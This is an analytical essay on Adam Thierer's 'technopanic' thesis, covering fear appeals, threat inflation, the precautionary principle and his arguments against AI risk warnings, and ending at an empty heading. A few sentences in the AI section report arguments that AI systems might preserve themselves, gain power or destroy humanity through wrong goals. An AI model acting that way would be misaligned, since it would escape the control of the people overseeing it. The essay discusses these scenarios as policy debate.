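# Adam Thierer's "Technopanics" Article and Its Use in the Debate over AI Risk

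## Why new technologies provoke panic, according to Thierer

A technopanic is a moral panic in which the public, politicians and academics respond intensely to a new medium or device, or to how people, especially the young, use it. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, argues that fears about new information technology usually go well beyond the evidence, and that laws based on those fears block learning and progress. He developed this argument in debates about pornography, predators, privacy and hacking on the internet. Since 2022 he has used it to dispute warnings about artificial intelligence.

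Thierer (2012) issued *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* as a working paper in February 2012, when he was at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University. He now works at the R Street Institute, a think tank in Washington. The *Minnesota Journal of Law, Science & Technology* published the final version a year later, and Thierer described it as the culmination of years of writing on the subject. As its title suggests, the article gives an account of why people panic, starting from logic, and then argues against precautionary regulation.

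### The fear appeal

Thierer takes the basic structure of arguments that appeal to fear from Douglas Walton, a philosopher who studied everyday reasoning. In the textbook *Fundamentals of Critical Argumentation*, Walton (2005) sets out what he calls the fear appeal in three steps. The speaker describes a situation that frightens the listener, warns that it will happen if the listener takes a certain action, and concludes that the listener should not take that action.

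Thierer (2013) uses the campaign against violent media as his example. In Walton's form, the argument is that violent films and video games make children violent in real life, that children who are allowed to play such games will behave aggressively or commit violence later, and that we should therefore not let them play. Thierer raises four objections. First, the premises may lack solid evidence, since researchers still dispute whether watching violence leads to committing it, and a crime that follows a game was not necessarily caused by it. Second, upbringing, mental state and family also influence whether a child becomes violent. Third, many children see violent scenes without ill effect, though others may suffer. Fourth, even if some games harm some children, a ban does not follow, because adults can screen part of what children see or teach them about it.

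Thierer then concludes that such arguments recur throughout technology policy "even though they are logical fallacies or based on outright myths." The distinction matters because a fallacy is a fault in reasoning that undermines an argument whatever the facts are, while only evidence can show that a premise is a myth.

Walton's work does not support the charge that fear appeals are fallacious. On the page that Thierer cites for the scheme, Walton judges that they can be "reasonable enough" as practical reasoning, or reasoning about what to do. One of his examples is an Australian television advertisement in which a young man, blind in one eye after a car crash, asks why he is being punished for undoing his seat belt for a couple of seconds. The advertisement uses fear to persuade people to keep their seat belts on, which is good advice.

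Walton (2000) had already examined fear and threat arguments in *Scare Tactics*. Logic textbooks had traditionally treated these arguments as fallacies, but Walton found some of them quite reasonable and others highly suspicious. In a review of the book, Snoeck Henkemans (2001) highlights Walton's distinction between weak and fallacious arguments, which bears directly on Thierer's claim. For Walton, an argument is weak if its author cannot answer the obvious questions about it, and fallacious only if the error or deception is severe enough to defeat the purpose of the conversation. Appeals to fear have no place in a discussion meant to test a claim critically, but they may be legitimate in a debate about what to do.

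Innocenti (2007), in *Evaluating Fear Appeals*, quotes Walton's view that anyone who accepts the premises of a fear appeal is "rationally bound" to accept its conclusion. The inference is not deductively valid, because there might be a better way to reach the same goal. Innocenti criticises other parts of Walton's theory but agrees that fear can serve reasoned debate. Her example is Patrick Henry, who made many frightening forecasts in Virginia's 1788 debates on the US Constitution to press the delegates to deliberate for longer. Thierer, by contrast, treats a rush to judgment as a common feature of panics.

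For policy purposes, the scheme is sound. If an outcome is bad, A leads to it, and there is no better way to avoid it, the listener has good reason not to do A. To test a particular case, Walton asks whether the fear is rational, whether not doing A would prevent the harm, and how likely the harm is if one does A. Thierer's objections to the video-game argument are of this kind. Three concern the likelihood of harm, and his point about screening concerns a better way to avoid it, a possibility Walton leaves open. The objections may well defeat the argument, but they would do so on the evidence and not because of its form. Thierer's own warning that precautionary rules will stifle innovation also has the form of a fear appeal and needs the same kind of support.

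In the working paper, Thierer put the case for cybersecurity regulation into Walton's form with the first premise that an attack "could be" catastrophic one day. In the published article, he changed "could be" to "will be". That makes the premise much easier to doubt, though "could be" is enough to give a legislator some reason to act.

### Moral panic, technopanic and threat inflation

Thierer calls technopanics the "real-world manifestations" of fear appeals. The idea comes from the British sociologist Stanley Cohen, who studied moral panics in the 1970s. In Cohen's account, a condition, episode or group comes to be seen as a threat to society's values. The mass media portray it in a stylised and stereotyped way, editors, bishops and politicians rally to defend those values, and accredited experts offer diagnoses and cures. People sometimes forget the panic once it passes, but it can also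 leave lasting changes in law and policy.

Alice Marwick applied the idea to technology in a 2008 essay on the social networking site MySpace. In a technopanic, as she describes it, people focus on new media, treat young people's use of it as a sickness, and end up trying to control either young people or the companies that make the products. Thierer broadens the term further to include fears about privacy and security that don't particularly involve children. He defines a true panic by the effort to demonise a technology and then control it.

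That test alone cannot separate a panic from a justified campaign, since people who have found a real hazard also denounce it and ask for rules. The distinction has to rest on threat inflation, a concept Thierer borrows from studies of foreign policy and calls the device "most crucial to all technopanics". The political scientists Jane Cramer and Trevor Thrall define it as an attempt by elites to create more concern about a threat than "a disinterested analysis would justify". Anyone who applies the term therefore first needs such an analysis, or at least a fair idea of what it would find.

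Sometimes the language makes the threat inflation obvious. Thierer collects phrases such as "digital Pearl Harbor", "cyber 9/11" and "privacy Chernobyl", and objects that no data breach or network attack had killed people on anything like the scale of the original events. Business has examples too. When AOL and Time Warner announced their merger in 2000, one columnist wrote of "new totalitarianisms", but by January 2003 the combined company had reported losses of $99 billion, and it later dropped AOL from its name. However, most of Thierer's argument is based on three episodes that depend on factual claims people could check.

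### Cyberporn, MySpace and the water pump

In July 1995 *Time* magazine ran a cover story on "smut from cyberspace", with a picture of a horrified child at a computer. The story relied largely on a study in the *Georgetown Law Journal* by Martin Rimm, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, who reported that 83.5% of images online were pornographic. Within weeks other researchers discredited the study for its poor methods and doubtful ethics, and Rimm turned out to have a history of publicity stunts. By then lawmakers had cited the *Time* article and Rimm's statistics in Congress, which soon passed the Communications Decency Act to try to ban indecent or obscene material online. This is the case in Thierer's article where an unreliable statistic did the most to help pass a law. But discrediting Rimm's study did not establish how much pornography was online or show that children were unlikely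 to come across it.

In November 2011 a cybersecurity blogger posted details of a supposed Russian attack on a water utility in Springfield, Illinois, where a pump had failed. A state intelligence centre had already issued a report on a "cyber intrusion". The *Washington Post* reported that foreign hackers had hit the plant, and other outlets compared the incident to Stuxnet, the cyber-attack on an Iranian nuclear facility. Representative Jim Langevin, the sponsor of a bill to expand regulation of private utilities, called it "a real wakeup call". Investigators from the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI then found that there had been no attack. A contractor who happened to be travelling in Russia had logged on to check the plant's systems, and the pump had failed for an unrelated electrical and mechanical reason. The episode is good evidence that an unchecked report can spread fast,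 but it doesn't show whether a real attacker could get in easily.

As MySpace and other social networking sites grew in 2005 and 2006, several state attorneys general and legislators began to call them a "predators' playground". A federal bill, the Deleting Online Predators Act, would have banned access to such sites in schools and libraries. It passed the House of Representatives with 410 votes in 2006 but died in the Senate. Many states considered their own limits on minors' access, but none became law. Thierer writes that the argument behind these bills "represented a logical fallacy", but the reason he gives is that the predator panic had almost no basis in fact. He cites the social media researcher danah boyd, who concluded that the myths and realities of the risk to teenagers were "completely disconnected". He also cites federal statistics on kidnapping. Of an estimated 150,200 abductions,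 only 115, less than a tenth of one percent, involved strangers taking children miles away.

### What the kidnapping figures count

The two numbers come from the same federal research programme but count different things. The 150,200 is the sum of 117,200 children abducted by family members and 33,000 abducted by others, as given in an overview from the Justice Department's juvenile justice office, OJJDP. These figures include only children whose caretaker did not know where they were, became alarmed and looked for them. The University of New Hampshire's *Kidnapping and Missing Children* page gives 203,900 family abductions for 1999, but in 43% of them the caretaker did not consider the child missing.

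The estimate of 115 comes from a survey of police forces. In *Nonfamily Abducted Children*, Finkelhor, Hammer and Sedlak (2002) define a "stereotypical kidnapping" as one in which a stranger or slight acquaintance keeps a child overnight, takes the child at least 50 miles, demands a ransom, means to keep the child for good, or kills the child. Complete strangers accounted for 71% of the cases. The estimate is imprecise, with a range of 60 to 170, and only 90 of the 115 children counted as missing.

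Putting like with like hardly disturbs Thierer's percentage:

| Comparison | Stereotypical kidnappings | All abductions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thierer's | 115 | 150,200 | 0.08% |
| Missing children only | 90 | 150,200 | 0.06% |
| All abducted children, missing or not | 115 | about 262,000 | 0.04% |

The comparison is fair on the narrow point that the kidnappings parents most dread are very rare, and if anything it favors the other side. A later study, *Child Victims of Stereotypical Kidnappings Known to Law Enforcement in 2011* (Wolak, Finkelhor and Sedlak, 2016), still calls such crimes rare. The magazine *Reason* gives the survey's total as 105, including 65 committed by strangers. By 2011 social networking sites had been popular for years.

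The comparison is a poor measure of what people feared from MySpace, though. The police survey covered 1997, before the site existed. More importantly, Thierer describes the fear as being that predators would reach children and abuse them, which can happen without a kidnapping of the rare kind. Finkelhor and colleagues also estimate 58,200 abductions by people outside the family under the broader legal definition, which can involve moving a child a short distance or holding one for an hour. The abductor sexually assaulted the child in nearly half of these cases. More than half of the victims knew the abductor, and the survey did not record how many had met that person online, so these cases do not show that the panic was justified. But they do show that "115 out of 150,200" alone understates how often people outside the family abduct and assault children. The relevant evidence for the claim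 about MySpace is boyd's research.

### Six causes

Thierer first attributes such recurring alarms to human psychology. People judge risk by what they can easily remember or imagine, so a plane crash or a shark attack seems a greater danger than a fall from a ladder. He then adds six more specific causes.

The first cause Thierer gives is generational difference. David Finkelhor, whose kidnapping figures appear above, coined the word "juvenoia" for exaggerated anxiety about what social change does to the young. The economist Tyler Cowen adds that people tend to be cultural optimists in youth and pessimists once they have children. The second cause is nostalgia and a general pessimism. Thierer quotes David Hume, who in 1777 called the tendency to run down one's own age and praise earlier ones "strongly rooted in human nature". He also quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who found that voters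 overestimate how bad economic problems are. The third cause is that frightening forecasts sell, because readers give more weight to bad news than to good.

Thierer gives the most concrete detail about the fourth cause, special interests. He praises the work of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit that Congress set up in 1984, but its income grows with the threats it identifies. The *Wall Street Journal* columnist Carl Bialik found that the center had repeatedly valued the online trade in child pornography at $20 billion a year but could not produce evidence for the figure. During the MySpace scare, companies that sold age-verification software lobbied for laws that would require it. Rival firms also stoke fears about each other. Google spent years urging governments to act against Microsoft's market power, and Microsoft later did the same to Google.

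Fifth, Thierer blames elitism among academics and intellectuals. He follows the economist Thomas Sowell's model of a crusade, in which an enlightened few warn of a great danger that the masses cannot see and call on government to curb the masses' behaviour. Thierer supports this point more with quotations than with measurements. The sixth cause, the "third-person effect", is backed by research. W. Phillips Davison of Columbia University proposed in 1983 that people expect a message to influence others more than it influences them. Later researchers connected this effect with support for restricting violent television, rap lyrics, video games and pornography. Davison observed that it is hard to find a censor who admits to having been harmed by the material. However, the effect concerns messages that might persuade or corrupt, so it does little to explain fear of a broken water pump.

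These causes explain how people can come to believe in a danger that does not exist, but they would spread alarm about a real danger equally well, since newspapers also sell copies by reporting real epidemics. Some incentives also work against alarm. Thierer quotes the economist Julian Simon's remark that interest groups warn of shortages while nobody has the same stake in good news about natural resources. Companies that sell a technology do have a stake in good news about it.

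### How the causes combine, and why panics pass

Thierer uses a diagram by the psychologist Christopher Ferguson, the "moral panic wheel", to show how the causes work together. Ferguson drew it to explain the alarm over violent video games. Activists and a small group of researchers promote the claim of harm. Some of those researchers have staked their reputations on it, and Ferguson suggests that funding bodies are more willing to support research on a problem than research that might find none. Journalists report the most negative results because an anxious public wants to read them. Politicians take up the cause to show concern for children, and opposing violent games appeals to both religious voters on the right and pacifists on the left. The public then grows more anxious and more receptive to the next alarming result.

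Nobody has to direct this process, which Thierer calls a fear cycle. He stresses that people may take part "either wittingly or unwittingly". The legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes a similar mechanism, social cascades, in which people amplify the signal that is influencing them. In the water-pump story, a short version of the cycle, somebody at the utility told a federal agency, the news reached the state intelligence centre, the press reported the centre's finding, and a congressman cited the incident as a reason to act.

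Thierer offers several guesses about why panics end, but no settled theory. New technologies may arrive so quickly that each new fear displaces the last. Journalists and elites may lose interest. People may simply get used to a novelty, as they did to cinema and rock music, which later generations came to respect. Thierer suspects that the cycles are speeding up, with more brief "mini-panics" and fewer sweeping ones, and he leaves the question to future research. His list omits the possibility that warnings sometimes lead people to take precautions that reduce the danger. New access laws cannot have calmed the fear of MySpace, because legislators passed none, but parents, schools and the sites themselves may have become more careful.

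## Thierer's case against precautionary regulation

Thierer thinks most technopanics pass in time but cause four kinds of harm first. They make people suspicious of one another, as when the fear of predators made men seem threatening merely for being near children. They reduce trust in the press, the government and advocacy groups, which then have trouble getting people to listen to warnings about real dangers. They draw attention away from more serious risks. They also lead to calls for information control, meaning legal limits on what people may publish, see or collect.

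Thierer relies mostly on quotations from other writers for the first three harms. The fourth matters most to his argument because, in each panic he examined, the people raising the alarm mainly proposed more regulation. He fears that such proposals will bring the precautionary principle into information policy.

### The precautionary principle and its alternatives

Thierer defines the precautionary principle as the view that, because any new technology could pose some theoretical danger, the law should keep people from using it until its developers prove that it will cause no harm. The journalist Ronald Bailey summarizes it as "anything new is guilty until proven innocent." The principle is best known from environmental law, but Thierer sees it spreading to online privacy.

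One of his examples is Amazon's Kindle Fire tablet, announced in 2011. To speed up browsing, the tablet sent web traffic through Amazon's servers, which gave the company more information about its customers' habits. At a hearing that October, Representative Joe Barton compared online data collection to quartering soldiers in people's homes, and Representative Ed Markey followed up with a letter of pointed questions. Thierer objects that nobody had to buy the $200 tablet and that owners could turn the feature off. But the lawmakers only criticized and questioned the feature and did not ban it, so the episode falls well short of the precautionary principle as he defines it.

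Thierer places the possible responses to a technological risk on a scale, from the most restrictive to the least:

| Response | What it involves | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Banning a product or censoring information | The ban on private ownership of uranium |
| Anticipatory regulation | Restricting uses before anyone has shown harm | Licences, restrictive default settings |
| Resiliency | Preparing people to cope with the risk | Education, labelling, parental controls |
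| Adaptation | Learning from experience and social norms | Hammers, knives, saws |

Thierer does not reject precaution altogether. He accepts that prohibition is "potentially the right answer" for technologies such as uranium, which most governments ban people from owning privately because unrestricted use could cause catastrophic destruction or loss of life. Hammers also cause injuries, and a few people have used them to kill, but governments do not license them or make buyers take a course. People learn to use them responsibly, sometimes by getting hurt.

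But he does not fully reconcile this exception with his general rule. Elsewhere in the article he writes that any decision to prohibit something or regulate it in advance must rest on "evidence of clear harm or market failure". The case for controlling uranium rests on what somebody might do with it, and a government that waited for private owners to cause clear harm would act too late.

Thierer regards both hammers and uranium as extreme cases. He thinks most disputes are over whether to choose anticipatory regulation or resiliency. He also distinguishes private caution from public rules. A family may sensibly ban a device at home while the neighbours try something else, but a law stops everyone from trying different approaches.

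### Why Thierer prefers trial and error

Thierer takes his argument about the burden of proof from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who is also the source of his account of social cascades. In "The Paralyzing Principle" (2002–03), Sunstein argued that the precautionary principle seems to impose a burden that innovators cannot meet. Thierer explains that critics can always describe some way a product might hurt someone, and no innovator can prove that it never will, so a law that requires such proof permits nothing new.

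This argument defeats a requirement to prove no harm at all, but many advance approval systems require less. Burnett (2009), in *Understanding the Precautionary Principle and Its Threat to Human Welfare*, also rejects the principle but notes that makers of prescription drugs and pesticides have long had to test their products extensively before selling them. Many of these products pass because regulators do not require perfect safety.

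Thierer complains that drug approval costs too much. In the 2016 edition of the Mercatus Center's *Permissionless Innovation*, he quotes Tim Chang, a venture capitalist whose reaction to business plans that need approval from the Food and Drug Administration is to "scream in fear and run away". That is a reason to examine the costs of approval, but they must then be compared with the injuries that testing prevents.

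Sunstein also argues that regulation creates risks of its own. A new drug may have side effects, but keeping it off the market leaves patients with the disease it treats. A regulator who applied the precautionary principle literally would have to forbid both selling the drug and withholding it.

Thierer based his preferred alternative on an idea from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky contrasted trial and error with "trial without error", in which people may try something only if they already know how it will turn out. Since they rarely know, they can do very little. Making trials harder to run also lets old hazards persist, because fewer people look for safer methods. Wildavsky thought that societies that allow trials become richer and more knowledgeable, and so cope better with surprises.

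Forbidding trials causes losses that are hard to see, since nobody can count the products that were never made. Thierer (2014), in *Permissionless Innovation*, uses the example of ARPANET, the US government network that preceded the internet. A 1982 handbook at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned students that using it for commercial profit was illegal. After the internet opened to business in the early 1990s, online shops, search engines and much else followed. The old rule reserved a government network for government business and had little to do with preventing harm, so it is a poor example of precaution, but it does illustrate how much people can lose to a restriction without noticing.

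One of Thierer's own sources, the economist Tim Harford, identifies a limit to trial and error. Thierer quotes his remark that adapting requires confidence that the cost of failure is one "we will be able to bear". People can learn from smashing a finger, but not from a mistake that kills them.

The same limit applies to legal remedies. Thierer prefers lawsuits over requiring approval in advance, because a firm that must pay for the damage its products cause has a reason to make them safer. *Irreparable Injury and the Limits of the Law of Torts* argues instead that governments must regulate some risks directly, because tort law works by repairing losses and cannot repair a death. This objection is strong for products that can kill but much weaker for most of the privacy disputes that interest Thierer.

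### Playgrounds and leaked information

Thierer illustrates resiliency with playgrounds. Many American schools and parks had removed climbing frames and other tall structures for fear of injuries and lawsuits. Ellen Sandseter, a Norwegian psychologist, argued that children need such equipment because they approach heights gradually and learn to master their fear. Thierer cites a report that children hurt in a fall before age nine are less likely to fear heights as teenagers. He also cites a study of 34 daycare centres, in which researchers found that stricter safety codes had made playgrounds less challenging and might be limiting children's exercise.

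The daycare study supports Thierer's point that a safety rule can harm health in another way. The finding about falls is weaker evidence, since bold children probably climb more, fall more and fear heights less to begin with. The example also complicates his preference for lawsuits, because by his own account the threat of being sued helped to strip the playgrounds. Liability after the event can therefore make people as timid as regulation in advance.

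His last argument is that, in practice, governments find it hard and expensive to stop information from spreading. Digital files are easy to copy and cheap to store, they travel over networks with no central point of control, and users publish a great deal about themselves. Thierer (2014), in *Privacy Law's Precautionary Principle Problem*, applies this argument to personal data and concludes that society should put its effort into education, privacy tools and better habits instead of new legal controls.

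The difficulty of recalling information also gives people a reason to be careful before they release it. Once a medical record has leaked, nobody can call it back, and teaching the patient good habits will not help much. Thierer's argument is stronger against attempts to suppress material that is already circulating than against rules on how a hospital stores its files.

Resiliency also depends on people using the help available. Thierer praises OnGuard Online, a US government website that teaches people about online threats, and the many tools that let parents filter content or users block tracking. He concedes in a footnote that many households will never use the privacy tools, but replies that what matters is that they exist for those who want them. Having the tools available may be enough to protect an adult's freedom to choose, but it does not protect a child whose parents never turn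 on a filter.

### The four-part test, applied to Gmail

Thierer ends the article with a four-part test for deciding whether to regulate a technology. His account of Gmail's launch has most of the facts needed to apply the test, though he does not do so himself. In 2004 Google offered users one gigabyte of free email storage, while Yahoo, the leading provider, offered less than ten megabytes. Google paid for the service by showing advertisements that software matched to keywords in each message. Some privacy advocates said that Google was going to "read users' emails" and campaigned to ban the practice.

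The first step in Thierer's test is to define the problem and determine whether there is real harm or a market failure. He sets a high bar and does not count annoyance or a feeling that something is "creepy". By that standard the case against Gmail was weak. Software did the scanning, the critics in Thierer's account had not shown that any user had lost anything, and people who disliked the service could use another. But Google's software also scanned messages from people who wrote to Gmail users and had never accepted Gmail's terms. Whether this harmed them depends on how much privacy matters in itself, and Thierer largely settles that question in advance by how he defines harm.

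Thierer argues that officials should next check whether existing law already covers the problem, whether the constitutional protection of free speech rules out a new law, and whether the benefits of a rule would exceed its costs. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could already punish companies for breaking their promises about personal data. It later reached settlements with Google and Facebook that required both to undergo privacy audits for twenty years. A ban on matching advertisements to messages would have made Google's advertising less profitable and so put at risk its offer of at least a hundred times Yahoo's storage.

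The third part is to look for less restrictive means, and Thierer generally prefers disclosure. When customers complained about unexpectedly high mobile phone bills, US regulators hinted at new rules, and the phone companies agreed to warn customers before they exceeded their limits. Thierer likes the result but admits that the concessions "weren't entirely voluntary". The milder remedy followed a threat of regulation, which counts in favour of letting regulators make such threats. For Gmail, a clear notice and a way to turn off the matching would have addressed much of the users' complaint, but not their correspondents'.

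Last, Thierer argues that if officials do adopt a rule, they should measure its results and let it expire unless they can justify keeping it. He later suggested a limit of eighteen months to two years. No ban on Gmail's advertising took effect, so only the outcome without one can be measured. By mid-2012 about 425 million people were using the service, and Thierer concludes that they had adapted their expectations of privacy. Growth on that scale suggests that users found the bargain worthwhile, but it does not show how many understood the scanning or what their correspondents thought of it.

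Nobody knew the 2012 figure in 2004, so a regulator then would have had to decide using the first three parts of the test. Those parts are enough to reject a ban, but they leave room for a disclosure rule. Under Thierer's time limit, that rule would have lapsed by 2006 unless somebody made the case for renewing it.

### Strong and weak precaution

The main objection to Thierer's case is that he refutes the strong version of the precautionary principle, while important legal texts contain a weaker one. The best known is the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Its Principle 15 applies only to threats of serious or irreversible damage. Where such threats exist, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This wording does not require innovators to prove anything, so Sunstein's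 argument about an impossible burden of proof does not apply to it.

Thierer did not invent the strong version, however. In 1998, a group of environmental advocates and scholars issued the Wingspread Statement, which puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. Burnett cites another critic, Julian Morris, who calls this the international standard definition. Burnett also reports that governments have written some version of the principle into a number of laws and treaties. A critic can fairly attack the strong version as long as he does not claim to have refuted the other versions too.

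In *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), Thierer later acknowledged that the precautionary principle has many versions and is "not always as rigid as its critics sometimes suggest". He objects that it does not tell officials when to take precautions or how to weigh the trade-offs. This is a fair criticism of the Rio wording, which does not define "serious" or "cost-effective". But Thierer's own rule, permissionless innovation, has the same gap. It lets people try new technology by default unless someone makes a "compelling case" that it will bring serious harm, and officials would still have to decide what counts as compelling.

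The practical disagreement is about serious dangers for which the evidence is real but incomplete. Under the Rio wording, a government may act on such evidence if the measure is cost-effective. Under Thierer's rule, the people who want restrictions bear the burden of proof, and experimentation continues until they meet it. Which rule is better depends on how bad the harm could be, whether it is reversible, and what society would lose by waiting. Neither Sunstein's point about proof nor Wildavsky's about learning shows that one rule is better in general.

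### When Thierer accepts precaution

Sunstein still supported some precaution despite his criticism. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), which Thierer cites and which came after the essay on paralysis, he proposed a narrower "anti-catastrophe principle" for potentially catastrophic risks to which regulators cannot assign a probability. Under this principle, regulators should still count the costs of prevention because, as Sunstein warns, steps against one catastrophe can create other catastrophic risks.

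Thierer defined his exceptions more precisely over time. In 2014 he wrote only that the law had sometimes overridden the freedom to experiment when a technology threatened extreme physical harm, and that such cases were extremely rare. In the revised Mercatus Center edition of 2016, he borrows the phrase "anti-catastrophe principle" and writes that precaution might make sense when a harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, but generally does not when the harm is improbable, psychological, distant, reversible or trivial. He also grants that the case for prudence is easier to make for human cloning and genetic experimentation, because they raise questions about what it means to be human.

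Thierer does not say clearly whether a harm must meet all five conditions. High probability appears in his table but not in the sentence that introduces it, which names the other four. A summary of his view in Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation* lists only three: irreversible, immediate and catastrophic. His examples in 2016 were uranium and bazookas. Any one owner of uranium is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, so strictly requiring high probability would rule out the uranium ban he accepts. The list makes better sense as a set of factors to weigh together, so that a very large possible harm can make up for a low probability. Even on that reading, Thierer requires more than Sunstein does, because Sunstein's principle is meant for cases in which nobody can say how probable the catastrophe is.

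## How Thierer applied the argument to AI

Thierer began applying his argument to AI before ChatGPT appeared. In July 2022 he published "How Science Fiction Dystopianism Shapes the Debate over AI & Robotics" in the magazine *Discourse*. The idea that science fiction shapes the debate fits his 2013 account, in which people judge a risk by how easily they can imagine it. Most people can imagine the events of *The Terminator*, but a film about a danger doesn't make that danger more or less likely to be real.

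OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In an open letter published on 22 March 2023, it asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied in *Time* that a pause was not enough and that the world should shut down all large training runs.

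Thierer responded that an AI technopanic seemed to be growing faster than any other he had covered in 31 years of work on technology policy. He wrote with Brent Orrell of the American Enterprise Institute and Chris Messerole of Brookings that the pause people most needed was "one on dystopian AI thinking". The three proposed relying on civil rights law, consumer protection, product recalls and the courts, and adding new rules as actual problems arose. Thierer also endorsed an editorial by Bloomberg's editors, who saw little harm in a short pause but expected it to grow into general opposition to progress.

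Thierer himself exaggerated Yudkowsky's position. He wrote that Yudkowsky wanted governments to be open to using nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky had written that governments should be willing to bomb an illegal data centre, and that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. This position was extreme, but Yudkowsky was not proposing the use of nuclear weapons.

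In 2023 Thierer also worked on three long studies of AI for the R Street Institute. One dealt with the culture of innovation, another with flexible regulation, and the third with existential risk and global governance, which he covered again in a 2024 primer.

### Four signs of panic

*The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) gives the fullest version of the argument as applied to AI. Nirit Weiss-Blatt is a communications researcher who studies technology journalism, and Taylor Barkley directs public policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies. The authors grant that AI systems "can pose real threats" and that many critics have argued soberly, but they object to fear appeals and threat inflation, which they think drown out those critics.

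They offer four signs that panic is influencing a piece of writing. First, the writer may use quasi-religious language about godlike machines or the end times. Second, the writer may keep alluding to dystopian films and then sympathise with violence or uprisings against the technology. Third, the writer may call for sweeping controls, such as surveillance of research, military action or global government. Fourth, the writer may tend to ignore the drawbacks of such measures.

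Several of their examples fit well. Peggy Noonan, a *Wall Street Journal* columnist, compared developing AI to biting the apple in Eden. Michael Cuenco, an editor at *American Affairs*, called for an indefinite ban on AI and a "Butlerian Jihad", after the war on computers in the *Dune* novels. Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, argued that panic was necessary and suggested that activists vandalise the headquarters of Microsoft and OpenAI. Yudkowsky's proposals, which included tracking every graphics processor sold, count as sweeping controls.

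Other examples fit the signs badly. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued that competition would favour AI systems that preserve themselves, and that people would have reasons to hand them more and more power. The passage Weiss-Blatt and colleagues quote from him contains no religious imagery, film reference or call for controls. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, corrected the *Terminator* story, writing that a superintelligence would probably destroy humanity by being competent and having the wrong goals, not by turning evil. Even Yudkowsky does not clearly show the fourth sign, since he names the risk of nuclear war and accepts it.

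More importantly, the signs concern how people write and what they propose, and they don't help a reader find out whether AI is dangerous. They may identify an article that deserves a second look, but an article can be right or wrong whether its tone is calm or lurid.

### Who gains from the alarm

The primer explains the alarm by developing Thierer's 2013 point about special interests. Weiss-Blatt distinguishes "AI Panic Marketing", in which companies advertise the power of their products by warning about them, from "Panic-as-a-Business", in which organisations raise money to prevent the catastrophe they predict.

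To support the marketing charge, Weiss-Blatt and colleagues cite a *New York Times* profile of the AI company Anthropic. It described employees who worried obsessively about doom, and appeared the day Anthropic launched its Claude 2 chatbot. They also cite OpenAI, which warned in July 2023 that superintelligence could cause human extinction and promised a fifth of its computing power to a team that would solve the problem. To support the fundraising charge, they report that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on recruiting and training people to work against "rogue AI".

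This evidence shows that some people gain from the alarm, but not that they invented it, because donors who sincerely believed in the danger would spend their money the same way. The marketing explanation also does little to explain why Yoshua Bengio, an academic pioneer of the field, signed both the pause letter and a second letter in May 2023. The second, a single sentence from the Center for AI Safety, put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

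The press has a simpler motive, which is to attract readers. Steve Rose, an editor at the *Guardian*, said his collection of worst-case scenarios for AI drew five times as many readers as the best-case scenarios. This is only one editor's comparison, but it supports Thierer's earlier claim that frightening forecasts sell.

The most useful evidence in this part of the primer comes from Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, who interviewed early signatories of the pause letter and found that most did not expect the apocalypse it warned of. One signatory, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, disagreed with almost every line of the letter. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues conclude that the signatories' concerns did not centre on extinction "at all". That goes too far, since the interviewers found that a few did share the letter's existential focus. But the study is a good reason not to assume that everyone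 who signs such a letter fears extinction.

### Did the alarm change policy?

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues fear that extreme rhetoric will produce extreme laws. They note that state legislators had introduced more than 90 AI bills by mid-2023, and that by April 2024 there were nearly 600 in the states and nearly 100 in Congress. These counts don't show that fear of extinction motivated the bills, and Weiss-Blatt and colleagues say that some lawmakers were responding to more mundane risks. Italy blocked ChatGPT for a month over privacy, and Senator Josh Hawley cited privacy and harm to children when he proposed a licensing system.

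The timing of two other pieces of the primer's evidence is a problem. One is a report for the State Department that compared advanced AI to weapons of mass destruction and recommended outlawing models above a certain level of computing power. The department commissioned it in November 2022, months before the open letters. The other is a pair of Monmouth University surveys, in which the share of Americans worried that AI could threaten the human race rose from 44% in 2015 to 56% in 2023. Monmouth published the second survey on 15 February 2023. The next day the *New York Times* ran Kevin Roose's story about a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which the primer treats as the turning point in the coverage. The pause letter came five weeks later. The panic that the primer mainly describes therefore did not cause the rise in the Monmouth figure.

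Britain is a better example. In April 2023 the investor Ian Hogarth proposed in the *Financial Times* that it should be illegal to try to build "God-like AI" anywhere except in an isolated, highly secure facility, which he called an "island". Two months later the British government chose him to lead its AI taskforce. His appointment suggests that the alarm had some influence, although Britain did not adopt the island plan.

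The authors' objections to such plans are stronger than their evidence about who caused what. Advocates of an island rarely explain how they would persuade China to close its own laboratories. A world authority powerful enough to police computing might become tyrannical, and countries might fight over who controls it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested that preventing catastrophe might require mass surveillance, perhaps with a camera necklace for every citizen. He admitted that this carried huge risks.

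Weiss-Blatt and colleagues compare these plans with Bertrand Russell's 1951 warning that human life would probably end within the century unless a single government held all the major weapons. The world rejected his advice and survived. They infer that people should find AI easier to manage, since it is not a weapon, though they also say that comparing the two risks is unhelpful. The example counts against the claim that only a world government can prevent disaster. But it offers little support for leaving dangerous technology to trial and error, because national governments control nuclear weapons and most of them forbid private citizens to own uranium, a ban that Thierer accepts.

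### What changed from 2013

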